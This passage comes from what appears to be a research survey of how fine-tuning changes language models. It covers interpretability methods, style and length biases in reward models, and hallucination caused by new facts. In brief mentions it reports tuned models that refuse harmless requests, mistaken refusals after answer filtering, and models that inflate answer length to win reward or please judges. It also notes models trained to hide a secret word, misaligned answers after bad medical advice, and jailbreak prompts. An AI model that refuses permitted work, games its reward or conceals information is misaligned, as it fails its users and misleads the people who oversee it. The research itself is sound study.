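*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these latents were artefacts of the training loss. To keep most strengths at zero, the original crosscoder adds a penalty of fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) for each latent. If the base model has the concept only weakly, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of representing it and push aⱼ to zero (complete shrinkage). The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent that are active on the same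 texts (latent decoupling). The total penalty is the same as for one shared latent, so the loss doesn't prevent this split.

One test for both artefacts measures how well each supposedly chat-only latent can explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. A version called BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text and does not penalize the length of their vectors. Most of its chat-only latents passed. They include latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on chat template tokens.

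Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the difference the crosscoder captures. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the upper half of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. The divergence was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens of a reply as over whole replies. Adding the crosscoder's latents removed 78% of the divergence over those early tokens but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it reconstructed.

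Crosscoders have more trouble with narrow fine-tuning. A small, rare change hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training uses the limited number of active latents for concepts that both models use all the time. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the latents for differences and adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models. In tests on ten narrowly tuned models, this method found latents that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened.

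### The average activation difference

For narrow fine-tuning, a much simpler calculation often works. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a starting model and its tuned version. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the starting model's middle-layer activations from the tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts. The average is a constant shift that the tuned model adds regardless of the input.

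In one study, researchers interpreted the difference in activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version by translating it into vocabulary tokens, and by adding a multiple of it to the tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. When it was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, with the difference added, its answer included the phrase "cozy cat coffee". The study covered 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it identified the subject in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

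The shift comes from a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. When the researchers cancelled the shift, the tuned models did worse on their training texts, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. If the training data also includes ordinary text, the same push raises the loss on that part, so the model has to learn to talk about baking only where it belongs. A shift that depends on context largely disappears from an average over unrelated texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably name even the general subject.

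Mixing ordinary texts into the training data also weakened the false beliefs some models had been trained to hold, most of all in a small Llama model, so part of the signal may have vanished because the models learned less. Still, a missing trace is poor evidence that training changed nothing. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than this one at every mixture they tried, up to two ordinary texts for each training text. Broad chat-tuning left little or no trace in the average difference, so results on narrowly tuned models are an unreliable guide to broadly tuned ones.

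*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe activation differences in sentences instead of tokens. For most of the models trained to conceal a secret word, these sentences included the word. The most informative token positions were in the template and system prompt, before the user's prompt. The method was less accurate than the best alternatives at detecting broad misconduct resulting from narrow training.

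### The contribution of fine-tuning to one response

The methods so far describe a pair of models in general. TuCo, short for "tuning contribution", gives a number for a single prompt. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each layer adds its output to a running total of activations. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run the tuned model as usual but also pass the running total at each layer through the base model's version of that layer. The base layer's output counts as the contribution of pretraining, and the tuned layer's output minus the base layer's counts as the contribution of fine-tuning. They add up each kind over all layers at the last token, giving two vectors P and F, and compute

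TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

TuCo (Tuning Contribution) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a prompt. It compares the lengths of two vectors: P, the sum of what the base model's layers would output given the fine-tuned model's intermediate states, and F, the sum of what fine-tuning adds to those outputs. TuCo is the length of F divided by the sum of the two lengths, so if P has length 8 and F has length 2, TuCo is 0.2. It was much lower on web text than on chat prompts. It was also lower on prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, especially those that succeeded.

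If fine-tuning's contribution is small throughout the network, the final activations are guaranteed to stay close to the base model's. A large contribution may still leave the answer unchanged, and its size doesn't show whether a difference is in tone or content. Besides measuring the contribution, Nuti and colleagues scaled it up and down while the model was running. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. They take this as a sign that such beliefs were strongly represented in the fine-tuning data, but exaggerating the update could also produce opinions that were absent from the data.

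### KV-cache patching

A tuned model might behave differently because it processes the prompt differently or because it selects output tokens differently. For each token, every attention layer of a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through these stored vectors, called the KV cache. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, October 2026) swaps the caches of a starting model and its tuned version. If the starting model shows the new behaviour when it generates text from the tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient for the behaviour. If the tuned model loses the behaviour when it generates text from the starting model's cache, the behaviour depends on the tuned model's own cache.

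One study trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then had the original and tuned models write from each other's cache. Conventions such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred with the cache in both directions. Dispositions such as agreeing with false claims also transferred to a large extent. For example, after training on bad medical advice, 7.2% of a Qwen model's answers were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers from its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it wrote from the tuned model's cache. Extracting records in JSON and converting requests into a formal notation did not transfer, because those tasks needed the tuned weights during writing.

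Swapping the cache one token at a time showed that a few positions account for most of the effect, mainly in the system prompt and the chat template. These tokens are identical in every training example, so training can store something like an instruction at fixed positions. Loos and Eberle compare the effect to learned steering that activates something the starting model can already do. They measured it with a score that is 0 when the patched model's output probabilities match the starting model's and 1 when they match the tuned model's. The score can also change when the patched model's probabilities move away from both, so it doesn't always match visible behaviour.

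The results also depend on the learning rate. At the rate used for most of the experiments, the Qwen model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the starting model's cache for the prompt. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers were still in German. The learning rate can therefore affect whether a trained convention depends mostly on how the model processes the prompt or partly on how it generates the answer.

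### The wrapper hypothesis

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early experimental test of the idea that fine-tuning activates existing abilities without altering them. The researchers used small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count a letter in a string, nearly always the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly one more time than a. The model learned to rely on this pattern and failed on strings without it.

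The fine-tuned model had apparently kept its method for counting a's and added a small correction, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's activations, could still recover the number of a's. When retrained on the original task, the model regained the ability faster than a model that had learned only to count b's could acquire it.

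They repeated the retraining on small models that write children's stories. These models had learned in pretraining to include plot twists, and were then fine-tuned by several methods to discourage them. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. However, some of the models already wrote more twists than the control before retraining. The two that started level with the control, at 12%, reached 56% and 44%, a smaller advantage.

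In experiments on larger models, the hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities is best supported for conventions and dispositions, which an unmodified model can display when it writes from another model's cache. Loos and Eberle also cite work in which fine-tuning improved the base model's existing mechanism for tracking objects. Their results for JSON extraction and formal notation are harder to interpret. The tuned weights must be active while the model writes, but they could be improving an old skill or supplying a new one. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate could change the underlying computation when the data offered no shortcut. Crosscoders can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations, so they can't test the hypothesis conclusively either. Minder and colleagues concluded in 2025 that there was still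 no conclusive evidence for it.

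## Style, format and topic

Fine-tuning changes a model's topics and style sooner, and with fewer trained weights, than it teaches the model facts. Researchers first showed this on small open models in 2023 and 2024. Later work has confirmed much of it, though reasoning models fit the pattern less well.

### Topic and style compared with facts

A model fine-tuned on medical abstracts may get better at predicting them because it has learned some medicine, or only because it has learned to expect a medical abstract. To separate these effects, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in several ways, each time changing only the topic, the style or the facts. One abstract describes a vaccine study of 148 transplant patients. The version with a new topic describes 148 artists experimenting with greyscale, and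 one version with a new style presents the vaccine study as a rap.

If two texts differ only in style, the difference between their log-probabilities shows how strongly the model favours one style over the other:

log [p(academic) / p(rap)] ≈ average log p(original) − average log p(rap version)

Zhang and Wu tracked this style ratio, and similar ones for topic and facts, while fine-tuning GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million abstracts. The topic and style ratios rose much faster than the ratio of true to false facts. Changes in topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on medical abstracts and most of the deterioration on general web text. The shift was largest in the first ten tokens of a text, and 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to produce it there.

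A LoRA adapter with a few hundredths of a percent as many weights as the model learned topic and style about as well as full fine-tuning, but it learned far less of the factual content on large training sets. A higher learning rate strengthened the preference for the training topic and style but did not increase the number of facts learned. Court opinions and reviews of car products gave similar results, although the style shift was weaker for the reviews, which vary more in style.

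Facts account for little of the change partly because they take up little of the text. An abstract's facts may be only a few names and numbers, while its style affects nearly every sentence, so a model could learn a fair amount of medicine and still change mostly in other ways. Zhang and Wu also acknowledge that some technical terms belong to both style and content. The results on adapter size and learning rate are better evidence that the model learns facts differently, because they compare facts with facts under different training conditions.

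Adding some Wikipedia text to the training data reduced the shift only modestly. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) addresses the shift more directly by stating the topic in the context before each training text. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more likely to complete "The text is about" with the training topic. When the topic was supplied, that probability barely changed, presumably because the model no longer had to learn which topic to expect. The constant activation shift in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* looks like the same kind of learning inside the network.

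### Where base and tuned models choose different tokens

Instruction tuning also changes style, and a token-by-token comparison shows where. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 Chat with its base model on 1,000 requests. The chat model answered each request, always choosing its most probable token. Given the same preceding text, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

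The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the two models agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. They also differed less as the answers went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

Lin and colleagues concluded that a prompt might replace much of the tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three polite, well-structured examples before each request. In their evaluation, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some instruction-tuned models. URIAL helped much less with mathematics. When Chen and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, LLaMA2-7B gained only about 1 percentage point. The 13B model rose from 6.6% to 17.7%, while its chat version scored 32.4%.

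The comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model is always given the tuned model's answer so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", it is very likely to continue with an answer. Counting positions also treats every token as equally important. In Chen and colleagues' bakery problem, 15 of the chat model's tokens differ from the base model's most probable token. Most of them affect only wording or layout, but one is a digit of the correct total.

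Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that base and fine-tuned models choose different tokens mostly where the base model is uncertain. On GSM8K, when Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. They then generated text with the base model and inserted a word from Llama 2 7B Chat whenever the base model was uncertain. About a tenth of the tokens came from the small model, and the base model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 33.8% to 57.9%, compared with 42.5% for the small model alone and 56.7% for Llama 2 70B Chat. Part of the gain must come from getting the base model to answer in a usable form. Some of the inserted words, such as "So, let's", also start a step-by-step solution, which the section on the steps of reasoning discusses.

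In reasoning models, the differences don't fade. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5B Qwen models that had no reasoning training. The models again differed mostly on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually at the start of a sentence. But the rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer and then rose to about 30%. A 1.5B reasoning model agreed with the 32B one much more closely throughout, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

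The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with fine-tuned versions on competition mathematics. Next-token probabilities barely changed at over 83% of positions after one form of RLVR and at over 98% after another. SFT changed them at many more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in Qwen3-14B. RL mostly promoted logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while SFT on a teacher model's solutions also promoted many words unrelated to the problem.

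### From raters' habits to longer answers

SFT teaches a model to copy the style of its examples, whereas preference fine-tuning can exaggerate a style that raters only slightly prefer. The exaggeration can start in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used preference data set. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time.

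To see what reward models had learned from their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that mainly one feature changed. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People who judged a sample of these pairs mostly agreed with the models, and the pairs differ from those in the training data, so the figure doesn't show that the models overvalue lists. The models failed more clearly on jargon and vague answers, where their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

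A small formatting bias in the training data can give a reward model a strong preference for that formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a controlled experiment that added pairs of answers differing only in formatting to clean training data, with the formatted copy labelled as better. Bold text was the only difference in 0.7% of the training pairs, and list formatting in 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Nothing else in the data contradicted the false rule, so learning it lowered the loss with almost no downside.

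The language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this for length by applying RLHF to 7B LLaMA models after SFT. It also tested replacing the learned reward with one that depended only on length. The win rates below are against the SFT model.

| Preference data | Mean tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
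|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange, technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The judges were OpenAI models that may favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. However, the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data for length, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

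Preference fine-tuning probably affects vocabulary in the same way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned one. That increase of more than 8,000% means little because the base model used the word only once or twice in the whole sample. The rise in "underscore", from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, is more reliable.

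Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between abstracts of similar length with more or fewer of these words. People preferred the abstract with more of them by only 52.4% to 47.6%. KL-penalised training can amplify such a slight preference, which corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal fine-tuned model multiplies the odds of the favoured abstract by e^(0.096/0.04), or about 11. Llama's developers also trained the model in other ways between the two versions, so the word counts alone can't show that preference fine-tuning was responsible.

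Developers now try to correct for length, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a length bias in every reward model tested, but not always in the same direction. Some newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto biases the developer hasn't corrected. It cites work in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

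### How tuned models write now

Base models tend to write more like people than their tuned versions do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human English. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("showing that…") two to five times as often as people, while base Llama models were closer to human writing.

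Some of the unnatural style predates fine-tuning. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared model output with human text on 24 features. Base models differed significantly from human text on 15 to 20 of them, and instruction-tuned models on 18 to 22. Of the four models studied in both base and tuned versions, three exaggerated the features more on average after tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B exaggerated them slightly less.

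Tuning can also remove formatting. In a small test on ten essay topics, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 Markdown features, such as headings and bold text, in the output of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but only 5 in the output of the tuned version. Comparisons between generations of models are harder to interpret. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote longer sentences than older models, with less varied words and grammar, but the models' pretraining also differed, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

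### Style in evaluation

Fine-tuning changes style easily, and raters respond to style, so a fine-tuned model can win comparisons without any gain in knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The fine-tuned models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its factual accuracy, and crowd workers rated them as competitive with ChatGPT. On targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

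Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-style model even though that model solved far fewer maths problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they differed most from human preferences on long and vague answers. The judges also favoured answers that agreed with the user (see the section on character and conduct). If the reward model and the judge share a bias, a model trained towards that bias will appear to have improved. Polished answers can mislead expert reviewers too (see the section on checking).

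Style-controlled ranking tries to remove such effects statistically. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, ranks models by fitting a strength s to each. Its style-controlled version adds the difference in style to the prediction:

p(a wins) = σ(sₐ − s_b + γd)

The length term, d, is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text. The fit uses all the votes to estimate the models' strengths and γ, the effect of style, together. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B with answers three times as long. Then d is 0.5 and the log-odds of a win are 0.41. If γ is 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for answers of equal length.

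*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that controlling for length substantially reorders Arena's ranking. When Arena's operators introduced style control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking is still an imperfect measure of substance. A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, and the correction removes some of the credit for that. It also doesn't adjust for unmeasured features, such as an assertive tone.

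Researchers can test a judge directly for bias toward longer answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of pairs of answers drawn from Arena votes. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. A judge that always picks the longer answer would disagree with every vote. Some of the votes may be careless, so even a good judge may disagree with some of them.

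## Facts and specialist knowledge

Developers often fine-tune a model to give it facts it lacks, such as a company's price list or the events of the past year. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach facts, but slowly, and a model that learns them this way tends to start giving false answers to questions it used to get right. Models for medicine and law have this problem too, and can also lose general ability.

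### New facts and false answers

Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that SFT on unfamiliar facts makes a model produce more false answers, or hallucinations, about facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment with newer models. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B each question 20 times, with different solved examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They dropped the rest and trained on 8,000 facts of each kind, written as short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" To measure hallucinations, they tested the model on known facts that were not in the training data.

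In the first one or two passes over the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on these other facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

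The SFT loss explains why the model learns the format first. Every example has the same format, so every example helps to teach it, and the format is all the model still has to learn for a fact it already knows. Learning that one town is in Peru doesn't help the model place the next town, so each unknown fact has to be learned separately, through repetition. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) needed 20 passes over their data to teach a model most of the new facts. They describe one to five passes as typical in practice.

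False answers can increase after small training runs. Ye, Yang and colleagues (*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, 2025) trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places, sorted into five groups by how often the base model already got them right. Accuracy on other questions peaked at 240 training examples, and models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14 points worse.

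That figure overstates the effect of the number of examples, because it compares training on 1,920 facts that Llama 3 8B never got right with training on 240 facts that it got right a quarter to half of the time. When both runs used facts the model never got right, accuracy was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 facts than with 240. The difference was only half a point (59.3% and 58.8%) when both used the partly known facts. At these sizes, more examples did serious harm mainly when the model didn't know the facts. The test questions were all about other facts, so the results don't show how many of the 1,920 the model learned.

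Ye and colleagues also took the Llama 3 8B model trained on 1,920 unknown facts and restored the original values of the 20% of its weights that had changed most. This removed over 90% of the total change, yet accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%, so the model still had many of the answers it had stopped giving. Restoring 60% of the weights brought accuracy down to 1.5%. By then the model was almost the base model again, so it had probably lost the answer format rather than the facts.

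### Interference between similar facts

There are several possible reasons why learning one fact can damage another. The model may learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts. It may run out of room for more facts. Or the new facts may interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the model facts that put invented places in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like labels but by no more than 4 points with the random ones. If the cause were a habit of guessing or a lack of room, the two drops should have been about the same. With 10,000 facts and two intermediate kinds of label,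 the drop grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the labels' activations became more similar to those of real cities.

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network represents each subject x by a vector kₓ and each answer y by a vector u_y, and a matrix W links the two, so that the score of answer y for subject x is u_y · Wkₓ. A training step on a new subject z with answer a adds η(u_a − ū)k_zᵀ to W. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The score of answer y for an old subject x then changes by

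η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_z · kₓ)

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises too, because Bergadena's vector is similar to Milan's. Learning the same fact about Loc_fcfb46ee affects Milan much less. Over many new facts about different countries, these side effects partly cancel, but the remaining disturbance grows with the square root of the number of facts, so a hundred times as many facts of the same kind produce about ten times the disturbance. The model gets Milan wrong once the disturbance exceeds the difference between Italy's score and the next country's. Kaplan and colleagues use this account to predict which facts will cause more forgetting, but not exactly how much.

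Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy of it as the teacher. Then they train on all the facts with an added penalty:

loss = SFT loss + KL(teacher ‖ model in training)

The penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities, including those for answers it had no reason to change. With the penalty, accuracy on the other known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. LoRA adapters and penalties on weight changes worked much less well. In the memory model, the harm is a shift in the scores of particular answers, and limiting the overall size of the weight change does little to prevent that shift.

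A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts can train only some of the layers. Besides attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
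| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. Factual accuracy fell by about 2.5 points after SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction set. With self-distillation, it rose to 3 points above its starting level, and a judge model rated the answers slightly higher than those from plain SFT.

Dang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model about some of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which every example about one attribute, such as the university, involved a person the model had never seen. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had been taught about. Just a few examples about new people reduced accuracy severely if the data had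 no examples of the same attribute for familiar people. As errors increased, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of familiar facts late in training restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

The two explanations may describe different stages of one process. However, in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward layers, with the attention weights frozen, caused the full damage. Weaker attention to the name could therefore result from changes elsewhere in the network. Half of their training data was also known facts, so mixing in known facts throughout training isn't always enough to prevent the damage.

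### Training only on what the model knows

Developers can also remove facts unfamiliar to the model from the training answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this for volunteers' answers to 3,468 prompts. GPT-5 mini split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced them with a refusal if too little was left.

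Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in biographies written by the model trained on the original answers, and 56.2% for the model trained on the rewritten answers. This improvement came largely from making fewer claims. Of the 500 biographies requested, the model trained on rewritten answers refused to write 252, while the other refused 4. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and these figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Most of the refusals were about people on whom the other model had invented facts. On another test, the model trained on rewritten answers refused 66% of questions about made-up concepts, compared with 44% for the other model, but more of its refusals were mistaken. Its average on four general tests was less than 1 point lower.

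To test the cause directly, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. In the biographies, 51.8% of claims had support when all the factual claims in the training answers were known, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Training on answers with half their claims unknown therefore did about as much harm as training on answers with only unknown claims. The answers also differed somewhat in length, and the test covers only one model. An earlier method, training on the base model's own answers, did not help because a base model invents facts too.

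This result supports the first explanation, that models learn to answer whether or not they know the answer. Kaplan and colleagues found little evidence for that explanation, but they were measuring something else. A model can forget that Milan is in Italy because of interference and also invent a birthplace for an obscure politician because the answers it was trained on always gave one. The section on confidence and variety discusses how training rewards such guesses.

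### Whether facts differ in kind from style

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, dispute the common advice that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for facts. They began with two experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that seem to confirm it. In the first, they trained ten versions of the model with LoRA adapters, each on 500 to 700 conversations in one tone, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic. Another model matched the replies to the tones with 96% accuracy. In the second, they trained the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about the weather and sport of 2024, after its pretraining data ended. It answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

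They argue that there is no clear line between the two tasks. A model can learn to write British English, then to write as a British person would, then to speak as an England player at the World Cup, then to speak as if England had won it, and finally it can learn that England did win. Each step is small, but together they lead from style to fact. If the results differ so much, something else about the two experiments must be responsible.

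Researchers trained nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models on data that varied in several respects, with about 10,000 characters of training text for each fact. The number of facts strongly affected accuracy, which fell roughly as a power of that number between 20 and 4,000 facts, even though the amount of text grew in proportion. Numbers were harder to learn than categories or emotions. When asked how many people had donated to a campaign, one model answered 912 instead of 578, getting only the number of digits right.

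Question-and-answer pairs were generally the best format for the training text, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst, even when the test was to fill in a missing part of such an article. Models did better when the test resembled the training data. They were poor at using a new fact as one step in longer reasoning, even when they could state the fact if asked directly, and training on similar reasoning examples only partly helped. Results did not differ significantly between facts about a real person, a fictional person and a character the model was to play.

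These factors explain much of the gap between the first two experiments. The Wikipedia experiment used articles containing hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, for training and tested those facts with questions. The tone experiment required very little learning, about 5 bits by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, and used the same format for training and testing.

The study makes a good case that facts are not a separate kind of thing for fine-tuning to learn, but that doesn't make them easy to teach. A product catalogue or a legal code has thousands of facts, many of them numbers, so in practice most knowledge is among the harder material to learn. The experiments didn't measure damage to facts the models already knew, so they don't affect the results on false answers. The data sets had about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the researchers expect different behaviour from training on far more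 text.

### Medical models and continued pretraining

Training on far more text usually means continued pretraining, in which the developer keeps training a base or instruction-tuned model to predict the next token on a large specialist corpus, such as medical papers. The text isn't divided into prompts and example answers, and the loss covers every token. A large corpus can state the same fact many times in different words, which data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rarely does. Becker and colleagues consider continued pretraining and retrieval better suited than SFT to adding facts. In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt.

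Most early open medical models came from continued pretraining, with disappointing results. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared seven of them with the models they started from, on 13 sets of medical questions. For each model and question set, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples, then kept the best. Only two of the seven, OpenBioLLM-70B and BioMistral-7B, showed significant improvements. Over all models and question sets, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

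Choosing prompts separately for each model had a large effect on the result. In tests without solved examples, the medical models seemed to win 70.5% of comparisons when both models used the prompt that suited the medical one and any difference counted as a win. With separate prompts and a test for statistical significance, they won 9.4%. Many of the medical models' losses came from how they formatted their answers. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models' output to the letter of an answer, the medical models' losses in the three-example tests fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while their wins stayed about the same. The medical models may have gained little because the pretraining data of general models often already includes the same medical papers.

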